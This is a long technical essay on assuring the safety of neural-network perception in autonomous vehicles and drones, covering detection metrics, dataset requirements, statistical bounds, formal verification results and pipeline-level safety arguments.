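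The position requirement is hard to check because it is in metres, while the detector outputs a box in an image. Testers usually score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many tests accept an IoU of 0.5. A predicted box with the same centre as the true one but half its area just passes, and its sides are about 71% as long as they should be. If the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, a sign 80 metres away will appear to be 80 / 0.71 ≈ 113 metres away. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres at that distance would require an IoU of about 0.97. If the car locates signs in another way, such as with a map, the detector's IoU does not show whether the car meets the requirement.

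To validate the link, the engineers need to show that any box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails the overlap test. Otherwise, a detector could pass the test while putting signs in the wrong place. Hawkins proposes showing the converse, that a box with too little overlap also breaks the limit, which would not rule this out.

### What mean average precision leaves out

Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single requirement on mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, testers gradually lower the confidence threshold for accepting a detection. At each threshold they record recall (the share of real signs found) and precision (the share of accepted detections that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. mAP is the mean of this area over object types, and often over several IoU limits.

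The required score of 0.90 does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the other 10% and makes no false detections scores exactly 0.90, so it meets the requirement on the network but fails the higher-level requirement of detection in 95% of frames.

Precision also depends on how common stop signs are in the test images. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the other frames. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%. On a road where one frame in 200 contains a stop sign, the same detector produces an average of 0.95 correct detections and 1.99 false ones in every 200 frames, so its precision falls to 32%. Hawkins says that verification data should not have the same balance as the development data, but the requirement does not specify what proportion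 of the images should contain a stop sign.

The mAP score also depends on the IoU limit, which Hawkins does not give. Borg and colleagues used a single limit of 0.5 to choose among versions of SMIRK's detector. By default, the software they used gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. A network that scores 0.90 by the first method could score much lower by the second. mAP also summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, whereas the car uses only one. Two detectors with the same mAP can differ at that threshold in how often they miss signs or detect signs that aren't there.

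Hawkins acknowledges that engineers must understand how each measure contributes to a composite. To do that, they would need separate limits on misses, false detections and position errors. Once they have these, the composite is useful mainly for comparing candidate networks.

### German images for British roads

The next step is to turn the requirements on the network into requirements on data. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads. One requirement allows only signs found on UK roads, and the developers met it by removing images of other signs. Another requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the UK regulations, but removing images does not supply the UK signs missing from the German data. The developers improved the balance by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and using fewer speed-limit images.

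The substitution probably does little harm for the stop sign, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, but other signs differ more. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 classifiers on synthetic images of 24 types of sign. They compared the current German, current Austrian and proposed Austrian designs, changing only the pictogram in the images. The classifiers generalised poorly to designs missing from their training data, even though the differences would hardly trouble a human driver. A British car has to recognise these other signs too, partly so that it does not mistake them for stop signs.

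British traffic also keeps to the left, so roadside signs usually appear on the opposite side of the image from German ones. One of the data requirements is that the images be representative of what the car's camera will record. The check in the example compares the performance and resolution of the two cameras, so it would not reveal this difference.

Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and number of classes match the set that Stallkamp and colleagues compiled, which contains 51,840 images in 43 classes. If it is the same set, the images come from about ten hours of daytime video, although darkness is one of the conditions in the example. They also show only about 1,700 physical signs, or roughly 40 per class. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one stop sign in 1,000 would require testing it on about 3,000 different stop signs without a miss.

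Hawkins reserves 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If developers choose those images at random, nearly identical pictures of one sign can end up in both the training and test data, which makes the test too easy. Stallkamp and colleagues prevented this by keeping all the images of a physical sign together. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, the German research institute that distributes the dataset, says each image shows a single sign with a narrow border. Such images suit a classifier, which only has to name the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in a street scene.

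The requirement for complete data is even harder to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations,

or 74,304 when multiplied by 43 types of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, and the requirement covers only viable ones. Even so, most of the difficult combinations would have to come from altered images. The developers in the example used mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, and they inspected random samples of the AI-generated results.

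### The fog test

Hawkins singles out fog as a particular challenge for the car's sensors. The verification is meant to show that the network can spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. It uses DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed to find how much haze, blur or change in contrast a network can tolerate. For haze, DeepCert replaces each pixel value *x* with

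*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*,

where *C* is the colour of the haze and *ε* runs from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (a uniform blank). For each image, a search program repeatedly halves the range of *ε* until it has found, to within 0.002, the level at which the network's answer becomes wrong. For small networks, DeepCert can also use formal verification, which covers every haze level up to a given value.

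The selected network in Hawkins's example keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to *ε* = 0.5, where each pixel is an equal mixture of scene and haze. It is hard to say how much fog this represents, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole image. In the usual physical model, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If *ε* = 0.5 describes a sign 80 metres away, visibility is about 350 metres, which is a light fog. If the sign is 20 metres away, visibility is about 86 metres. The requirement covers "low", "medium" and "high" fog, but Hawkins does not link those words to values of *ε* and reports no test of human drivers in fog. The test is therefore a useful measure of tolerance to one kind of image change, but it does not support the comparison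 with a human.

It is also unclear which network the graph describes. Hawkins calls it Model 3b. Paterson and colleagues also have a model 3B, which sorts small cropped images into seven speed limits and does not recognise stop signs. They score it by accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly. Hawkins does not say whether the two are the same network. If they are, the graph illustrates the method but is not evidence about stop signs.

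The experiments by Paterson and colleagues give a good reason to run such tests. Their model 3A was slightly more accurate than 3B on clear images, at 98.8% against 98.4%, but 3B did better above a haze level of about 0.7. A developer who chose by accuracy on clear images would pick the worse network for dense haze. Haze hardly affected recognition of the 50 km/h sign, but this was because both networks classified a completely blank image as a 50 km/h sign, so the apparent robustness would not help on the road.

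Hawkins's example stops after verifying the component and doesn't validate it in the complete vehicle. The detector is never connected to the tracking and braking software, so the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles is never measured.

Even a perfect detector would not guarantee that the car stops. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in simulation, separately from perception errors, in scenarios where obeying a sign required a deliberate choice, such as taking a longer permitted route. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, which is unsurprising because they had no explicit access to traffic rules. Further training on examples of lawful driving raised one planner's result from 5.9% to 72.3%, but it still failed in more than a quarter of cases.

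### AMLAS and its assumption about requirements

Much of the stop-sign example follows AMLAS, the York framework that SMIRK's developers also used. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component, taking account of backup components and human oversight.
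2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable performance and robustness for the model.
3. Data: they specify, collect and check separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: developers train candidate models, record their decisions and select one.
5. Verification: testers examine the selected model with data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: engineers integrate the component and test it within the system.

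Each AMLAS stage has a template for its part of the safety argument. The first template contains an explicit assumption that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption, so a developer can complete the AMLAS argument for a stop-sign detector without showing that detecting the sign in 95% of frames is the right target.

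Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a perception component and what they can write as explicit requirements. They point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 mph is less dangerous than mistaking it for 70, although a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally. They also warn that relying too heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but behave in unintended ways. The mAP requirement in the later BSI example carries this risk.

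AMLAS proposes checking the written requirements by simulating a system whose component meets them. For the stop-sign detector, engineers could simulate a component that never detects one sign in 20 and always detects the others. The car would drive past some stop signs without stopping, and the engineers would discover the problem before training any network.

### SMIRK under AMLAS

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK through all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 items of evidence it calls for. They generated images from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The scenarios used eight pedestrian figures, and the team assigned different ones to training, internal testing and verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network did the verification.

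The team took the requirement for 93% accuracy from an illustrative example in AMLAS and adapted the other performance targets from earlier research on pedestrian detection, instead of deriving the targets from a calculation of acceptable risk. They then checked the accuracy figure in a feasibility study and in system tests. This was reasonable for a demonstrator, but it means that even a complete safety case can contain a target that was not derived from the hazard.

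One of the targets limits clustered misses. In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten frames a second, the detector must miss a pedestrian at most once. The table compares the verification results within 80 metres for the detector alone and with the anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data.

| Result within 80 metres | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
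| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so SMIRK needs the anomaly detector, but adding it results in about 14 times as many missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues report that the combination meets every requirement. For sequences, however, they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3%, and the combination fails the requirement as they first wrote it, which allows only 1%.

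The results for separate groups are more worrying. The only adult male figure in the verification data was a construction worker. The detector alone missed this figure 54 times. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number to 2,600, or about one image in 26. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, and the adult woman for only 13. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector may have rejected work clothes as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result, and it is not visible in the overall scores.

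Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking at all. SMIRK braked in all 25 closed-loop tests with pedestrians, but only four of those tests used the construction worker, which is too few to rule out occasional failures. It correctly refrained from braking in all 13 standard scenarios with simple shapes.

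### Requirements on sequences of frames

Research on perception requirements increasingly starts from the sequence of errors that would cause an accident. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, varying both the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps between detections. Gap length had a much greater effect on collisions. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

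*The missing link* (2021) provides a template for using this insight in a safety case. Engineers first define a hazardous pattern of errors over time, such as a run of misses. They then write an expression that limits the probability of that pattern in terms of errors in single frames, a step that Hawkins's stop-sign example lacks. The expression may differ between conditions because rain, for example, can disturb many frames in a row.

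*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after the detector misses it nine times in a row. According to a braking-physics calculation, five more misses lead to a crash, so the engineers can concentrate on runs of 14 misses. A different tracker or a higher speed would change the number, so a requirement derived this way applies to one network in one vehicle.

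Engineers also need to write such requirements precisely enough for a computer to check. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for this purpose. One example requirement is that any car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame was also present in the previous one. A program can search recorded data for violations, such as a car that the detector missed in one frame and found in the next.

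A different approach begins with the vehicle's failure rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines the rate of serious perception errors with the time spent in each speed range and the probability of a dangerous traffic situation in that range. If 1% of driving time involved a situation in which such an error would cause a failure, a target of one vehicle failure in 10,000 hours would allow one serious error in 100 hours. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold entirely, according to the paper. The result would also be wrong if the same conditions made both errors and dangerous situations more likely. Fog, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the camera and also prevent the pedestrian from seeing the car.

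Other proposals start from what the vehicle must be able to do. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes capability graphs, which assign safety requirements to the vehicle's capabilities and then to individual functions. Stopping at a junction, for instance, depends on recognising the sign, locating the line and braking. *What's Really Different with AI?* also uses such capabilities as a starting point for breaking vehicle safety indicators down into component metrics. These structures help engineers see where a requirement belongs, but engineers must still determine its numerical value. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) calls translating high-level goals into low-level specifications a major open issue.

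### Scores weighted by danger

Even with good requirements on sequences, an average can give a missed pedestrian ten metres ahead the same weight as a missed parked car across the street. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that accounts for each object's speed, direction, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines a safety score for objects with one for lane detection into a single score between 0 and 1, and states that this score cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe. Like mAP, a weighted score can hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere, and its designers have to decide how much each kind of error counts.

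Some metrics change the definition of a correct detection. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and rejects detections that place an object too far beyond its true position. Hawkins's limit of 1.2 metres treats errors in both directions alike, although placing a stop sign too far away makes the car brake too late, which is more dangerous than stopping early because the sign was placed too near. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a metric called USC, which rewards a predicted box for covering the whole object, both as seen from the car and from above. A box that leaves out the rear corner of a lorry could lead the planner to steer into it. The paper compares USC with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, which supports the metric better than arguing that a metric's weights seem sensible.

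Testers can also weigh detection errors by their effect on the planned path. They run the planner once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, then measure how far the two paths diverge. An error that leaves the path unchanged adds nothing to the score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* argues that the score has no clear physical meaning for an individual error, unlike a quantity such as the braking an error would require. The score also depends on the planner, so a manufacturer that replaces the planner has to evaluate the detector again, even if the network is unchanged.

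## What can be shown about a neural network on its own?

Once engineers have set a requirement for a detector, they must show that the trained network meets it. They usually start by testing it on images that were not used in training. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in these images, or 1%. Its miss rate on the road could be higher, because these pedestrians are a sample of those the car will meet.

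### The margin of error in a test score

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading a sample is likely to be. For *n* independent test images, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by *ε* or more is at most exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this probability to 5% gives 95% confidence and a margin of

*ε* = √(ln 20 / 2*n*) = √(2.996 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012,

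or 1.2 percentage points. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 2.2%. Safety targets are far finer than this. At 20 frames a second, one incident in 10,000 hours means one in 720 million frames, although most single-frame errors cause no incident. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion images.

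The inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes it as a basis for certifying AI systems, warns that developers might retrain or abandon networks that are safe enough. An exact calculation gives a tighter limit when errors are rare. If the detector missed none of the 10,000 pedestrians, its true miss rate would be below 0.03% with the same confidence. With either method, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above the limit.

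Engineers can also start from a safety objective and calculate how large the test must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an aircraft function. It bases the margin of error on the slack in the required miss rate and allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bound fails. If the slack were one percentage point and the margin were half of that, the engineers would need about 138,000 independent images.

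Independence is hard to achieve. SMIRK's 152,186 verification images would give a margin of 0.3 points if they were independent, but many are neighbouring frames from the same simulated scenario, so the formula does not apply. Developers also weaken the result if they use the test images to choose a network. Choosing among 100 candidates with 10,000 images widens the margin from 1.2 to 1.9 points, because the chosen network may have scored well by luck.

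Above all, the test images must cover the conditions the car will meet, in the same proportions. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night. Its true miss rate is 2.9%. A test on 10,000 daytime images would probably give a rate near 1% and an upper limit near 2.2%, still below the true rate. Adding more daytime images would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 1%.

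### Whether the data match the conditions of use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, on how to approve machine-learning applications. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project examined data representativeness, guarantees of generalisation (performance on new data) and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, testing methods on speech from air traffic controllers, photographs of aircraft damage and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

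A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant condition, and representative if it contains them in the right proportions. These aims conflict, because developers must over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) identified more than fifteen factors that affect the two properties and drew on more than 80 publications for ways to assess them. None of the tools they tested could isolate even a subset of these factors. The methods gave useful hints for tables of numbers and images, but experts had to interpret the results. The method they tried for speech did not help.

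Measuring completeness objectively would require knowing everything the system could encounter, and how often, so tools measure substitutes such as the variety of the images or the similarity between them. A similarity measure can detect 3,000 near-duplicate images, but not the absence of wheelchair users. Galibert and colleagues recommend deriving data requirements from the operational design domain, then using the trained network's errors to find gaps. This is sensible, but experts must still judge whether the main condition of Hoeffding's inequality holds.

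### Calibrated confidence

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that nine in ten detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group.

Good calibration lets a fusion module weight the camera correctly against the radar. A perfectly calibrated detector can still be inaccurate, for example if it assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every detection and is right 60% of the time. Calibration also does not help when the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, because without a box there is no confidence to check.

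Conformal prediction, which Galibert and colleagues list among the methods that can supplement other evidence, turns confidence into a guarantee. For a traffic-sign classifier, it works as follows:

1. Engineers run the network on 1,000 new labelled images. For each image, they record an error score, equal to one minus the confidence that the network gave to the correct sign.
2. They sort the scores and take the 951st smallest as a limit.
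3. On the road, the system outputs every type of sign whose score is within the limit.

The resulting set contains the correct sign at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the network is. A poor network produces larger sets, such as "30, 50 or 80", from which the planner can choose the lowest speed. The guarantee again holds only if the road images resemble the calibration images, and it applies only to the average. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, coverage could be 99% by day and 59% at night and still average 95%.

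### Robustness testing

The fog test for stop signs is a robustness test. Other robustness tests use alterations ranging from noise in single pixels to unfamiliar objects or whole scenarios. These tests help engineers set operating limits, but they cover only the alterations the engineers thought of and the images they chose to alter.

A more demanding test searches for the most harmful small change to an image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 such problems for three networks that classify German traffic signs. Each problem allows every pixel value to change by up to a fixed amount, from 1 to 15. The winning tool found a change that altered the classification in 36 of them. Each network has 15 problems, so at least six of the 36 involve the most accurate network, which classifies 96% of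 its test images correctly. Such carefully chosen changes are unlikely to arise by chance on a road, so the count is not a failure rate, but it does show that high accuracy is poor evidence of robustness.

An unsuccessful search for failures is also weak evidence that a network has none. Another set of problems in the competition contains deliberately hidden failures. A basic tool that begins with a standard search found none of them, while the two strongest tools found 39 and 45.

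### Generalisation bounds

Some theoretical bounds need no held-out images. They limit the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data, using properties of the network and the training method. The simplest version extends the calculation for choosing among 100 candidates to every network that training could have produced. If there are *K* of these, the margin is

*ε* = √((ln *K* + ln 20) / 2*n*),

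where *n* is now the number of training images. If a computer stores each of the 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's detector as a 32-bit number, *K* is 2 to the power of 240 million. With a million independent training images, the margin is about 9, or 900 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For a network with 13,000 parameters, the same formula gives 38 points.

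Researchers have devised much tighter bounds, but large networks remain a problem. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks in aviation, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights improve as performance on new data gets worse. EASA asks for quantified bounds in its guidance but acknowledges that they are typically too loose for large networks, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

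That paper proposes avoiding statistics by rounding the inputs to a finite grid and running the network on every point. This leaves no sampling error, but it is practical only with a few inputs. Five inputs with 100 values each give ten billion cases. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values, and even if each had only two possible settings, the number of possible images would have more than 2,400 digits.

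### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region without running the network on each one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers define the region, for example all versions of one image in which no pixel value changes by more than a set amount.
2. They state what the output must satisfy, such as "the classification stays the same".
3. The tool calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take for any input in the region, layer by layer. If even the worst possible output is acceptable, the property holds.
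4. If the limits are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation.

The process ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A network with two neurons is enough to illustrate why splitting helps. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and its neurons are of a common type that replaces negative values with zero. They compute max(0, *x* − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − *x*), and the network adds the results. The engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Each neuron can reach 0.5, so the tool's initial upper limit is 1, which is too high to prove this. If the tool splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, one neuron is zero in each half, so the output cannot exceed 0.5 and the proof is complete.

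A network with 300 such neurons could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools avoid most of them by tightening the limits, but the time needed can still grow very quickly as the network and the region get larger.

At the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

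| Networks | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for drones (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 × 52-pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers chosen to include hard cases | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

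The difficulty of a proof depends on the region and the training method as well as the network's size. The tool handled the network with 138 million parameters but proved nothing about much smaller traffic-sign networks. Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this often makes it much less accurate. One of the networks in the last row classified only 57% of small photographs correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35%.

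The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error and the fourth-placed tool had 94. A safety case that relies on a proof from one of these tools therefore needs evidence about the tool as well. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that can be checked separately as a long-term goal for the competition. Progress is otherwise quick. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

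### Why "every pedestrian is detected" has no formal specification

A verification tool needs a mathematical description of the inputs. For the aircraft parts, engineers can specify that certain sensor readings must lead to a predicted life within a certain range. To verify that "every pedestrian is detected", they would have to describe, in pixel values, all images that contain a pedestrian, but rules can only partly define what a pedestrian looks like. A formula that could reliably pick out these images could replace the network in the car.

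Engineers therefore prove narrower properties. Each object-detector problem starts with one image in which the network finds an object. The tool must prove that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. Each of the 66 proofs covers one such set of changes, and none applies to a pedestrian in a new pose or a different street.

Placing an image generator in front of the network can widen the region. Another set of problems in the competition uses a generator with five inputs, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The tool can then check whether a second network estimates the distance correctly across a whole range of distances and surroundings. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Even a complete proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone would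 still have to show that these include the images the camera will capture, which is the problem of dataset completeness again.

### Explaining the network's internals

Engineers may try to avoid these limits by examining how the network reaches its decisions. A simple method is to cover parts of an image in turn and record how far the detector's confidence falls. If covering the pedestrian lowers confidence only slightly but covering the zebra crossing lowers it a lot, the detector has probably learned to associate people with crossings. The engineers can then test it on images of people elsewhere in the road and add such images to the training data.

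Other methods examine individual neurons or groups of neurons to find out what they respond to. All of these methods are good at suggesting faults to look for but much weaker as evidence that no fault exists, because an explanation of one decision may not apply to the next, and a plausible account may leave out part of the calculation. Galibert and colleagues consider formal methods, combined with practical assessment, suitable for judging which parts of an input a network relies on, and otherwise point to expert judgement. An engineer's explanation can support an argument about a known weakness, but it does not supply the missing specification.

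### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu should be a favourable case for model-level evidence, because its inputs are a few numbers instead of an image. It advises a drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds.

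In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a verification method and used it to check ten properties of these networks. They proved one of the properties for 42 networks, which never output "no conflict" in specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Another property, that a distant intruder should never make "no conflict" the worst-rated option, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property had been too strict. Another failure was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

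Some of these proofs took days of computing in total, and the method ran out of time on others. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. But every property concerns a single piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether a drone that follows the advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated that question under generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each instruction at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They divided all near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within about 150 metres of each other at the same altitude, into 1.27 million groups. A program then worked backwards from each group in one-second steps. At each step it rounded the possible earlier positions, headings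 and speeds to a grid and ran the networks to find which of these states would have produced the advice that led to the later states. If the path led back to a starting point beyond the system's range of 18.5 kilometres, the program had found an encounter that ends in a near-collision.

The analysis usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, the drone turned as soon as the intruder came within range but was too slow to get clear. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. A third lasted 159 seconds, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The angle to the intruder jumped from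 −180° to +180° at the moment of the switch. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They did prove a more limited version safe, one that rounds its inputs before running the networks and requires the drone to fly at 305 to 366 metres per second. The proof checks for collisions only once a second and does not extend to the original networks. With the original networks, they found an unsafe encounter at a slightly lower speed, 294 metres per second.

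All of this is consistent with the 2017 proofs. The researchers proved that the network always orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but the turn can still come too late or be in the wrong direction. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of instructions and on how far both aircraft move between them. The engineers would also have needed an argument that the ten properties together keep the aircraft apart, and none existed.

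System-level testing could also easily have missed the problem. Developers had evaluated an early version of the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, comparing the risk of collision with and without the system. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran ran their own batches of 1.5 million random encounters under ideal conditions. They found about 17 near-collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about seven across 100 batches when the aircraft started at different altitudes. Even 150 million simulations of each kind did not reveal the failures at the highest drone speeds.

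The backward search succeeded because it combined the actual networks with equations for the aircraft's motion. Its conclusion was about the system, but reaching it required running the networks on very many individual states. Applying the search to a camera-based braking system would also require a model of the image the camera records in each situation, including every way a pedestrian might look.

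## Why is safety usually argued for the whole pipeline?

Manufacturers usually build the safety argument around the pipeline, the chain that runs from the sensors through perception, tracking and planning to the brakes and steering. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Harm happens when a vehicle hits someone, and a network by itself cannot hit anyone.
2. The same detection error can be harmless or fatal, depending on speed, distance and the planned path.
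3. Later stages of the pipeline correct many errors.
4. Nobody can show from tests of a network alone that it fails as rarely as a vehicle must.

If these hold, a network's errors matter only through their effect on the vehicle, and the vehicle's behaviour is the most relevant evidence.

### Harm depends on the situation

Few people dispute that harm happens at the system level. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) cites Pai for the view that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around it.

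A short calculation shows how much the situation matters. Suppose a detector overlooks a stationary car and finds it only when it is *R* metres ahead. If the approaching vehicle travels at *v* metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to react, it must brake at

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − 0.3*v*))

to stop in time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* grades missed objects with calculations of this kind. It treats braking below 2 metres per second squared as safe, above 6 as an emergency and 10 as the physical limit.

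| Speed | Found at 50 m | Found at 20 m | Found at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² | Cannot stop |
| 100 km/h | 9.3 m/s² | Cannot stop | Cannot stop |

The planned path matters too. In one recording, a detector missed a car in its own lane for 38 frames. Avoiding the car by braking alone would have required the maximum of 10, but a gentle lane change would have been enough.

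The paper applied its metrics to three perception systems on two sets of recorded drives, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors may be higher, because the metrics ignore lanes. In one set, about 90% of the missed cars graded as critical were not in the vehicle's path. Ranking systems by their number of errors can also be misleading. In the same set, one system reported 40,172 non-existent cars and another reported 36,239, but the first system's false reports would have caused a third less unnecessary braking.

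### What later stages correct

*The missing link* calculates the risk for a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. As in the earlier stopped-car example, the tracker bridges short gaps, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. In 1,479 recorded frames from uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time. The paper raises this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

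Σ C(55, *k*) × 0.067ᵏ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, summed from *k* = 14 to 55,

or one approach in 87,000. Here C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55.

The example also illustrates the fourth premise. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses at most one image in 87,000, engineers would need about 260,000 independent images with no misses. The pipeline argument reaches the same one-in-87,000 figure from 1,479 frames and a mediocre detector, but only by assuming that misses are independent.

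Even so, the result falls well short of a realistic target. Including crowded scenes raises the probability to about one in 10,000. The paper assumes a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h gives one crash in about 125 hours of driving. This rate is a cautious upper limit, but it is 80 times the one incident in 10,000 hours that Li proposes for automated driving.

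*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) supports arguing safety for the whole pipeline. In its model, a missed or late detection leads to an accident only if the driving policy, which decides how the car responds, also fails on the same hazard. These double failures are rarer than policy failures after a correct detection, largely because of the failure rates chosen for the model.

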